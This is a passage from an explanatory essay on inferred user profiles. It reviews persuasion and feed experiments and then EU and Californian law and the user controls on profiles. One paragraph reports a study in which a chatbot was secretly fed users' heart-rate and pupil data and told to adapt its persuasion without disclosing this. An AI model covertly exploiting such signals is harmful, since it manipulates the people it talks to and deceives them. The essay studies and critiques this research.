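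More recent work has mostly compared language models with people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against stronger opponents in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

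That advantage seems to come from the amount of information the models provide rather than from knowing the audience. The models averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

The same research also measured a choice, donating real money to Save the Children, and found the models more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) likewise reports that language models outperformed people in donation appeals at different levels of personalisation. That comparison doesn't show how much personalisation added, if anything.

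Some of the change in opinion appears to last. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. At that rate, a ten-point change would leave about four points. This lasting change in opinion is not a preference shift in Nora's sense. The figure also covers the effect of the whole conversation, but if the part due to personal data faded at the same rate, less than 0.2 points would remain.

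### Changing the feed

Experiments on real feeds involve longer exposure than a single conversation. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some users to a chronological feed for three months, in a study of more than 20,000 people on each platform. Those users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly.

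A related experiment by Nyhan and colleagues (2023) kept Facebook's ranking but showed people about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. It also found no measurable effect on their attitudes. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison feed in these experiments was not Facebook's usual one.

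In 2025 Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Seeing more or fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms changed how warmly people felt about that party by about 2 points out of 100. The experiment shows that content can affect feelings, but it did not test what an individual profile adds, because the ranking targeted a type of post.

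Gauthier and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 experiment in which about 5,000 American users of X used either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on several issues. Those who switched the other way did not move in the opposite direction. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow after switching feeds.

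Past recommendations might also explain why turning off Facebook's algorithm had so little effect. If years of recommendations have shaped whom someone follows, a chronological feed will still show posts from those accounts. Three months without recommendations would not undo Nora's decision to follow 30 parenting accounts, so earlier recommendations could still affect what she sees even if they never changed what she wants.

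All of these experiments measured opinions, and none isolated the effect of the inferred profile. An algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in many ways besides using a profile, such as ranking popular posts higher. To measure what a profile adds, researchers could rank one group's feeds using each person's own profile and another group's using an average user's profile, keeping everything else the same.

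### Bots that watch YouTube

Suppose a man watches increasingly partisan videos on YouTube. The recommender may be leading him there, or he may be looking for them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations with "counterfactual bots", programs that use YouTube as if they were viewers:

1. Several bots watch the same videos that a real person watched, so that YouTube builds a similar profile of each.
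2. One bot then continues with the videos the person really watched next.
3. The others follow a fixed rule, such as always choosing from the top of the recommendations.
4. The researchers compare how partisan the videos are.

On average, bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did. The difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan material, whose recommendations were more moderate than the videos they chose.

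In a second experiment, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video became moderate after about 30 videos, whatever the bot had watched before, but the home page changed more slowly. This is evidence of how quickly a deployed system follows a change in behaviour, and it shows that one service can have several profiles of a person, or at least several ways of using one, that update at different speeds.

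Bots have no preferences, so they can show what a system recommends to an account with a certain history, but not whether the recommendations change what anyone wants. A real person might ignore the moderate recommendations, and hardly anyone follows a fixed rule as the bots do. The histories also came from people who had used YouTube, so earlier recommendations may have influenced choices that the comparison attributes to the person. If recommendations in March got Nora interested in sleep training, a comparison using a bot that started from her history in June would attribute that interest to her.

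### Using a detected moment of change

The experiments so far mostly concern stable traits or ordinary use. A more specific worry is that a system could detect someone's pregnancy, breakup or sleepless week and use that moment to influence them.

In the closest experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on how participants' heart rate and pupil size had changed since its last message, along with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the data. Participants did not know about this during the first two conversations.

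People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. The average extra shift was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, though the results are compatible with anything from 0.06 to 1.07.

This doesn't prove that the chatbot found the right moment, because in the conversations without the data, the researchers also removed the instructions to infer a state and adapt to it. The chatbot asked questions in 68% of its replies when it had both the data and the instructions, compared with 92% when it had neither, so it may have been more persuasive just because it was more assertive. A better comparison would keep the instructions but secretly supply another person's heart rate. The study was also small, used a prototype and measured opinions immediately afterwards.

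Target is the best-known case outside a laboratory. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the retailer predicted which customers were pregnant and used the predictions to time coupons for baby products. The report did not compare these customers with similar ones who received no coupons, so it can't show whether the coupons led them to buy more, to buy from Target instead of another shop, or to want anything they would not have wanted anyway.

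None of these studies shows a deployed system using a detected moment of change to alter what someone wants. A company could test this by sending the same offers to everyone it flags as a new parent, half of them immediately and the other half at a random later time, then asking both groups months afterwards what they want. Large platforms have enough data and users to run this test, and they don't have to publish the results.

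The evidence for smaller effects is much better. Randomised experiments have repeatedly found that showing people a predicted rating shifts their own ratings by a fraction of a star and can change how much they will pay. A conversation with a language model can change political opinions by around ten points, and some of that change remains a month later, but giving the model a few personal facts about someone adds less than one point. Feeds can affect opinions in some settings, though the largest experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant change. An inferred profile could plausibly cause a lasting change in preferences, and the music study hints at this, but no experiment covered here has established it.

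## Legal rights and user controls over inferred profiles

Nora can object to a profile without showing that it changed what she wants. People in the European Union and California have legal rights over what companies infer about them, and many services let users see or edit part of their profiles. Both kinds of control work less well for inferences than for facts people supplied themselves.

### Inferences under the GDPR

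The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone, for example by predicting their health, interests or personal preferences. The entry "parenting" in Nora's profile is therefore personal data, even though the app inferred it. In a 2017 case about exam scripts, the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that opinions and assessments of a person can be personal data.

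| Right | What Nora can ask for | Difficulty with inferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | A copy of her data, including what the app inferred | If the profile is a user embedding, she may get a list of numbers that she can't interpret |
| Correction | A fix for inaccurate data | "60% likely to be pregnant" isn't clearly inaccurate, even if she isn't pregnant |
| Erasure | Deletion on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent | The company may infer the same thing again |
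| Objection | An end to profiling for direct marketing, with no reason needed | For some other purposes, the company can continue if it has compelling grounds |
| Portability | The data she provided, in a form another service can use | Regulators' guidance leaves out inferences |

### Sensitive facts that data reveal indirectly

The GDPR prohibits the use of especially sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Nora's purchases of lotion and vitamins are not explicitly health data, so the prohibition applies to them only if it also covers data from which sensitive facts can be inferred.

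In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, and they could name a spouse or partner, which may reveal whether someone is gay. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Court's conclusion that publication was "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation and therefore counted as processing sensitive data. *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, describes this as a broad interpretation that also covers data indirectly revealing health or political views.

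The Court has since gone further. In 2023 it held, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the customer might be buying them for someone else. A shop that labelled Nora "pregnant" would therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that the label was only a guess.

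These rulings don't settle how weak a clue can be and still count as sensitive data. A medicine order points to a health condition fairly directly, but Kozaczuk and colleagues identified some new parents from patterns across many ordinary purchases. If each of those purchases were sensitive data, shops might need explicit consent just to keep sales records. A narrower reading would apply the extra protection only once a company uses the purchases to draw a sensitive conclusion.

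In late 2025, however, the European Commission came close to proposing that the extra protection cover only data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that under a leaked draft of the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, traits inferred through profiling would no longer have qualified automatically. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) warned about an employer that tracks work phones, notices regular lunchtime visits to a health clinic, and infers an illness. Under the draft, the employer could have kept that inference on file for decisions about promotion.

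The official proposal left this change out, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reported that Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), was "quite relieved". The EDPB brings together Europe's privacy regulators.

### Explaining an automated decision

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court interpreted this restriction broadly in 2023, ruling that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

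Case C-203/22 concerned how much a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling as requiring an explanation that lets the person understand and challenge the decision. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must tell a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests (MLex, 2025).

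This helps someone who is refused a loan because of her profile more than it helps Nora. An app that ranks baby videos above pasta videos doesn't usually make a decision with significant effects. But under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), showing someone particular content could count as a decision, notably when it can have serious consequences for her.

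### Advertising, feeds and manipulative AI

The Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, even if they consent, and from showing minors any advertisements based on profiling. Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling.

Under the guidelines, platforms should present the two kinds of feed equally and should not nudge people towards the profiled one. While the unprofiled feed is on, they should also stop collecting data to profile the user. Otherwise, if Nora switched off personalisation for the summer, her profile could keep growing until she switched it back on in September. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court of first instance ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of an unprofiled feed, because its apps kept returning them to the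 profiled one.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with manipulation. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three further conditions hold:

1. The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
2. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

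A separate ban covers AI that harmfully exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that the simplification measures Parliament approved in June 2026 kept the law's main provisions.

Inducing a preference shift does not by itself break these rules. The planning feed in the two-topic example greatly raised Nora's interest in arguments about infant sleep, but a regulator would still have to show that it impaired her judgement and that the lost sleep was significant harm. The second ban doesn't clearly cover a breakup or a difficult pregnancy, although that is when targeting worries people most.

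### What the EU may change next

None of the Digital Omnibus changes to the GDPR was law in early December 2026. Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Parliament expected to settle its own in February. Three of the proposals affect inferred profiles:

- **What counts as personal data.** The Commission wanted this to depend on whether the company holding the data could identify the person. A user embedding stored under a random code might then have fallen outside the GDPR in the hands of some companies. Member states rejected the change, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.
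- **Access requests.** The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, as an abuse of the right. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the latter being the regulator for EU institutions, oppose defining abuse that way. Such a rule could hinder research like Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT memories, whose participants requested their data in order to donate it.
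- **Automated decisions.** The Commission wanted to make it easier to justify them as necessary for a contract, even when a person could have reached the same decision. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* notes that the regulators want to keep the existing prohibition in principle.

The Commission published another proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would extend the DSA's limits on profile-based advertising from platforms to other traders. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision under consumer law, and that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Both points could support a complaint about a feed that keeps a sleepless new parent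 scrolling.

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) does less about inferred weaknesses than its stated purpose suggests. Its explanatory text refers to a mandate to tackle online profiling, especially where companies exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the article on advertising lacks a general ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, although the ban was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment. Meineck's *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (2026) criticises the proposal for treating personalised advertising and addictive design too gently.

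### California and the 2022 opinion

The definition of personal information in California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly includes inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes.

In March 2022 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that people can see inferences a business generated about them itself, unless the business shows that an exception applies. This holds even if the inference came from public records that the law doesn't otherwise cover. A business may keep its algorithm secret, but that does not entitle it to withhold the inferences. The right covers only inferences used to build a profile, so a shop that works out a customer's full postcode only to deliver a parcel does not have to disclose it.

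The opinion carries weight with courts but doesn't bind them. The law's right to deletion is narrower than its right to know, because it covers only information a business collected from the consumer. Nora could demand to see the label "pregnant" in a shop's files and have the shop delete her purchase records, but the shop could argue that it may keep the label because it produced the inference itself. Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information, which doesn't help if the inference is true.

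### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that European law protects inferences less than other personal data, and proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". It would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning ones that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify three things:

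1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. For example, a health insurer that wanted to infer pregnancy from grocery purchases would have to justify using them for that purpose and defend the accuracy of its model.

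One objection is that an inference can be statistically sound and still wrong about the person. In Kozaczuk and colleagues' data, the search for new parents did far better than chance, yet at least half of the people on its list would not have reported a new child. If reliability were the test, a company could also defend itself by collecting more data about everyone. The first two conditions partly answer these objections, since a regulator could reject even an accurate inference about pregnancy, but someone would have to decide which of thousands of different inferences are acceptable.

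I think the proposal is most useful for decisions such as credit, jobs and insurance, where there are few enough uses for a regulator to examine each one. It would do little about feeds, because no single ranking is an important decision, even if a year of rankings affects what someone wants.

### Why deleting an entry may not delete the inference

A profile entry is often computed from data stored elsewhere, so deleting the entry may not keep it from coming back. Suppose Nora deletes "parenting" in June. If the app rebuilds her profile from the 20 videos she finished that month, ten of which were about parenting, the entry returns with the same 50% share. If she also removes three of the parenting videos from her history, parenting still makes up 7 of the remaining 17, or 41%.

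Removing all ten may not be enough either. The app might keep using an embedding computed before the deletion, or infer the interest again from people with similar habits. A model trained on her behaviour does not change when she deletes her history, unless the company retrains it or otherwise removes her influence. Deleting the entry could still be worthwhile if the app stores the request as an instruction not to use the topic, but then it has to keep a record of the request.

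Chatbots have similar layers. OpenAI tells users that deleting a conversation does not delete the memories ChatGPT saved from it, so someone who wants to remove a fact has to delete both. Users can't view or delete individual details that ChatGPT infers from past chats.

Correcting an entry is better than deleting it when the evidence was real but the conclusion was wrong. If a user can explain that "these videos were for my sister", the app can avoid drawing the same conclusion from similar viewing later. An expiry date suits interests that will end on their own. Google, for example, lets people delete their YouTube history automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months. With the shortest setting, videos from a June night feed would be gone by the end of September, but Nora would also lose the older history needed to tell a seasonal interest from a lasting one.

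### What the main services let people change

| Service | Main controls |
| --- | --- |
| Instagram | A summary of main interests, and a box for asking to see more or less of a topic |
| Spotify | An option to exclude tracks or playlists from the taste profile |
| YouTube | Feedback buttons, and a watch history that users can pause, edit or delete |
| ChatGPT | A list of saved memories, and a switch for using past chats |
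| Claude | A written memory summary that users can read and edit |
| Gemini | Saved instructions, a switch for using past chats, and deletion of chat activity |

Instagram and Claude let users read and edit the profile itself, while Spotify's exclusions and YouTube's history controls change the evidence behind a profile that users may never see. A person could use every one of YouTube's controls without learning what the company had inferred about her.

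There is little public evidence about how many people use the newer editors or how well the edits work. Spotify's researchers tested written requests on its taste profiles, but only offline, and the results were mixed, as described earlier. The best evidence from a live service concerns YouTube's older buttons.

### Do feedback buttons work?

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, published a study of 22,722 people who had installed its browser extension, which added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the participant's group, or nothing if the participant was in the control group. Mozilla estimated how many similar recommendations each kind of feedback prevented.

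| Feedback | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
| --- | --- |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube objected that its controls do not block whole topics because doing so could create echo chambers. That fairly describes the buttons' purpose, but someone who clicks "Not interested" on a tenth video arguing about sleep training probably wants to avoid the whole topic.

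A later audit by Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) found the same button much more effective. Their automated accounts watched many videos on one topic and then tried one method of removing it. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a video.

YouTube may have improved the button between the studies, but the studies also tested different situations. The automated accounts clicked repeatedly and had stopped watching the topic, whereas Mozilla's participants had long histories and could go on watching similar videos after rejecting one. If Nora clicks "Not interested" at breakfast and finishes three sleep-training videos that night, the app has more evidence for the interest than against it. The button may therefore work less well for a topic she can't resist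 than for one she has finished with.

People also have to know that a control exists. In a survey of 300 American adults that accompanied the 2024 audit, 44% did not know about the "Not interested" button.

Showing people how their feedback will change their recommendations can help them give it more carefully. Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*, built a news site where users could hover over "like" to preview these changes. People preferred the preview with the changes highlighted, found the system more transparent and became choosier about what they liked. The paper also cites research in which having controls made people more satisfied even when the controls did nothing. Survey answers about feeling in control therefore can't alone show that a tool works.

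### Steering with named features

Instead of reacting to videos one at a time, Nora could adjust the features of her profile directly. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, propose a way to do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that can break a user embedding into named features. They place the SAE inside the recommender, which then works in four steps:

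1. An encoder turns the user's history into an embedding.
2. The SAE turns the embedding into features, most of them inactive, with labels such as "love stories".
3. The user raises the features she wants more of.
4. The system turns the adjusted features back into an embedding and uses it to score every item.

Because the recommendations pass through the SAE, changing a feature changes what the user sees, an advantage over an SAE that only describes a finished recommender. The researchers report that the recommender can stay as accurate with the SAE added, though some recommender designs tolerate it better than others. They also report that raising a feature steers recommendations in the intended direction.

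In the earlier two-number example, Nora's June embedding was (0.38, 0.46), with a weight of 0.3 for cooking. Doubling that weight gives (0.38, 0.76), which moves her towards cooking videos and leaves the parenting weight at 0.5. But her history hasn't changed, so her embedding will return to (0.38, 0.46) the next time the app computes it, unless the app saves her setting.

A company's staff could use the same controls. Spišák and colleagues describe an editor who raises the feature for the film director David Lynch, even for a user who has shown no interest in his films. They present this as a tool for curated recommendations, and it may well be a good one. But a panel of named features gives Nora more control only if she can see what others have changed.

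### More control or more work?

The best argument for letting users see their profiles is that they know things the system doesn't. Nora knows whether the baby is hers or her sister's, and asking her would settle that more reliably than any amount of viewing data. Most of the inferences that made people uncomfortable in Monteiro and colleagues' study were wrong, so letting people correct errors would address a real complaint.

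Reviewing inferred interests takes time, though. Facebook listed an average of 524 interests per person in Bashir and colleagues' audit. Checking that one company's list at five seconds per interest would take about 44 minutes, and the list would keep changing. In the Compass experiment on YouTube Shorts, people hardly ever updated their preferences unless the tool prompted them.

EU politicians are having the same argument about addictive design. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, adults would have to switch off features such as endless scrolling themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, defends this by saying that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks in language apps. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that one member of the European Parliament expects the result to be another cookie banner. *The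 EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written by an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, also argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

Editing a profile can also reveal more than leaving it alone. If Nora confirms "pregnant", the company knows what it had only guessed. If she has a miscarriage and asks for no more baby videos, the company may learn from her request something she has told nobody. In experiments published in 2013, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that giving people more control over the release of their information made them more willing to disclose sensitive details, even when the risk from others' access to those details had grown. A well-designed profile editor could also lead people to disclose more.

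I think visible profiles are worth having for ordinary interests, where a wrong entry does little harm and the user is the best judge. They are a poor substitute for limits on sensitive inferences, because people would have to find each inference before they could object to it. A service can reduce the work users do and the information they disclose by asking only about changes that would affect what it shows, accepting deletions without a reason, and never using corrections to target advertisements. A single setting that applies everywhere would also help. The Commission proposed one for online tracking that people could set once in their browser and websites would have to respect, but member states rejected it in October 2026, as Rudl reported.
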